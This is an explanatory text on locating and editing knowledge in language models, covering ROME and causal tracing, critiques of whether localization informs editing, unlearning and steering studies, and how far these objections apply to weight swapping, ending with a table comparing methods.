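In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix so that a model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. They first looked for where the model recalls a fact, using causal tracing, which is activation patching within a single model. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer. They then copied internal states from the first run into the noisy run, one at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back.

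In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where it raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value Wk, which carries information about it. An edit then takes three steps:

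1. Find the key by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the end of the subject's name, with different random text in front.
2. Find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent searches for it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that k now produces v.

The last step uses the formula

W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

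The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ reduces the change's effect on them. Multiplying W(new) by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended.

For example, suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 3). The edit adds 3 to one entry of W. The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 3), and the unrelated key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, gives (1, 4) instead of (1, 1). A ROME edit can affect similar subjects in the same way.

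On a standard test with 10,000 facts, editing with ROME raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. A weight swap could do this only with a donor that already gives the new answer. ROME needs no donor because it calculates v to produce that answer.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as support for their account of where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* challenged that reasoning by checking 652 facts individually in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If causal tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on facts traced to the edited layer. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing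 results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. The 94.7% may mostly reflect the failure of edits at the last layer. But the study also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

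The study suggests an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. Causal tracing is used to look for the layers that already carry a fact, while an editing test finds layers where a new fact could be stored.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives a further reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. The researchers began with 16 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple steering vectors worked far better in those heads than in 16 random ones. But when the researchers optimised the edit separately for each set, the random heads often did just as well. The first comparison had measured only how well the simple vectors worked in each set, which can differ from how well an optimised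 edit would work there.

Later work found localization more useful, at least when it identifies a mechanism and when edits are judged by more than a changed answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts about athletes and their sports in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing weights by causal tracing was often no better than training the whole model, in line with the original objection. Training only the MLPs that look up an athlete's sport made the old answers harder to recover, whether with multiple-choice questions or by retraining on half of the edited facts. This is compatible with the GPT-J result, because many layers may be able to override an answer even if only a few contain the information that must be removed.

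In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts whose location they had chosen. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details and let each group of details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing such details mostly missed those weights, and the details could resurface. A simple method removed the details much more reliably when it was given the correct weights. However, ordinary training may not confine a fact to so few weights.

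Knowing where a behaviour is located doesn't predict how easily it can be changed. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. In five models, the late MLP layers wrote the sign. Subtracting a single direction corrected 13 of 14 errors in one test on Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly.

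Testing an intervention at low strength may predict its effects better than locating where the model represents the relevant information. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tried to predict which steering directions would change an answer without damaging related knowledge. Measures of where the model represented the answer helped little. The response to weak steering was the best predictor of the response to stronger steering.

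### How far the objection reaches weight swaps

Causal tracing measures one thing and ROME then changes another, so the two can disagree. This objection applies much less to a weight swap, which is both the measurement and the change. If new weights in layer 10 recover 60% of a behaviour, they have produced that 60% in the hybrid model, so there is no need for a separate step from locating the behaviour to intervening on it.

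Weight swapping also reduces the problem of optimised edits. The random heads worked because the researchers could design a new edit for each one, but a swap uses only the weights the donor already has from training. Swapping a random component whose weights didn't change can't recover any of the behaviour. Searching for a mask brings back some of the freedom to optimise, as with the learned masks for fine-tuned skills.

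The objection applies fully when someone uses a swap to decide where to make a new change. A swap finds where one training run put a behaviour, and another run might put it elsewhere. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that a model's mechanisms move during fine-tuning, so a location found beforehand is a poor guide to which weights to train. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained adapters to correct AI agents' mistakes. Limiting the adapter to layers that seemed responsible beat the default in all three runs on Qwen, but the approach failed in different ways on Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4.

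Researchers use causal tracing for facts learned in pre-training partly because there may be no suitable earlier checkpoint to swap with.

Models like those in *LACUNA* could provide a direct test of weight swapping, because researchers know in advance which weights hold each group of facts. A researcher would reset one group's weights to their values from before the training and count how many of that group's facts the model still gives. The existing models suit only swaps of individual weights, because each group's 5% is scattered at random and nearly every head and neuron contains some of it. Testing a method like Weight Patching would require confining each group of facts to whole neurons or heads.

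| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which weight changes from training are enough for a behaviour, or necessary for it? | Weight swap, in both directions | Needs two related checkpoints, and other weights might do as well |
| Where does a signal matter while the model runs? | Activation patching, within one model or between two | Can point to components that training never changed |
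| Can a push in one direction change the behaviour? | Activation steering | The model may not normally use that direction |
| What happens if the whole fine-tuning change is weakened, reversed or combined with another? | Task arithmetic | Doesn't locate the behaviour |
| Can a few narrow examples shift a trait more broadly? | Contrastive weight steering | Needs two fine-tuned models, and the unrelated changes may not fully cancel |
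| What did fine-tuning change, if nobody knows what to look for? | Reading directions in the weight difference | Can miss changes spread over many directions |
| How can one fact be changed without a donor model? | Model editing, such as ROME | Success doesn't show where the model stored the old fact |
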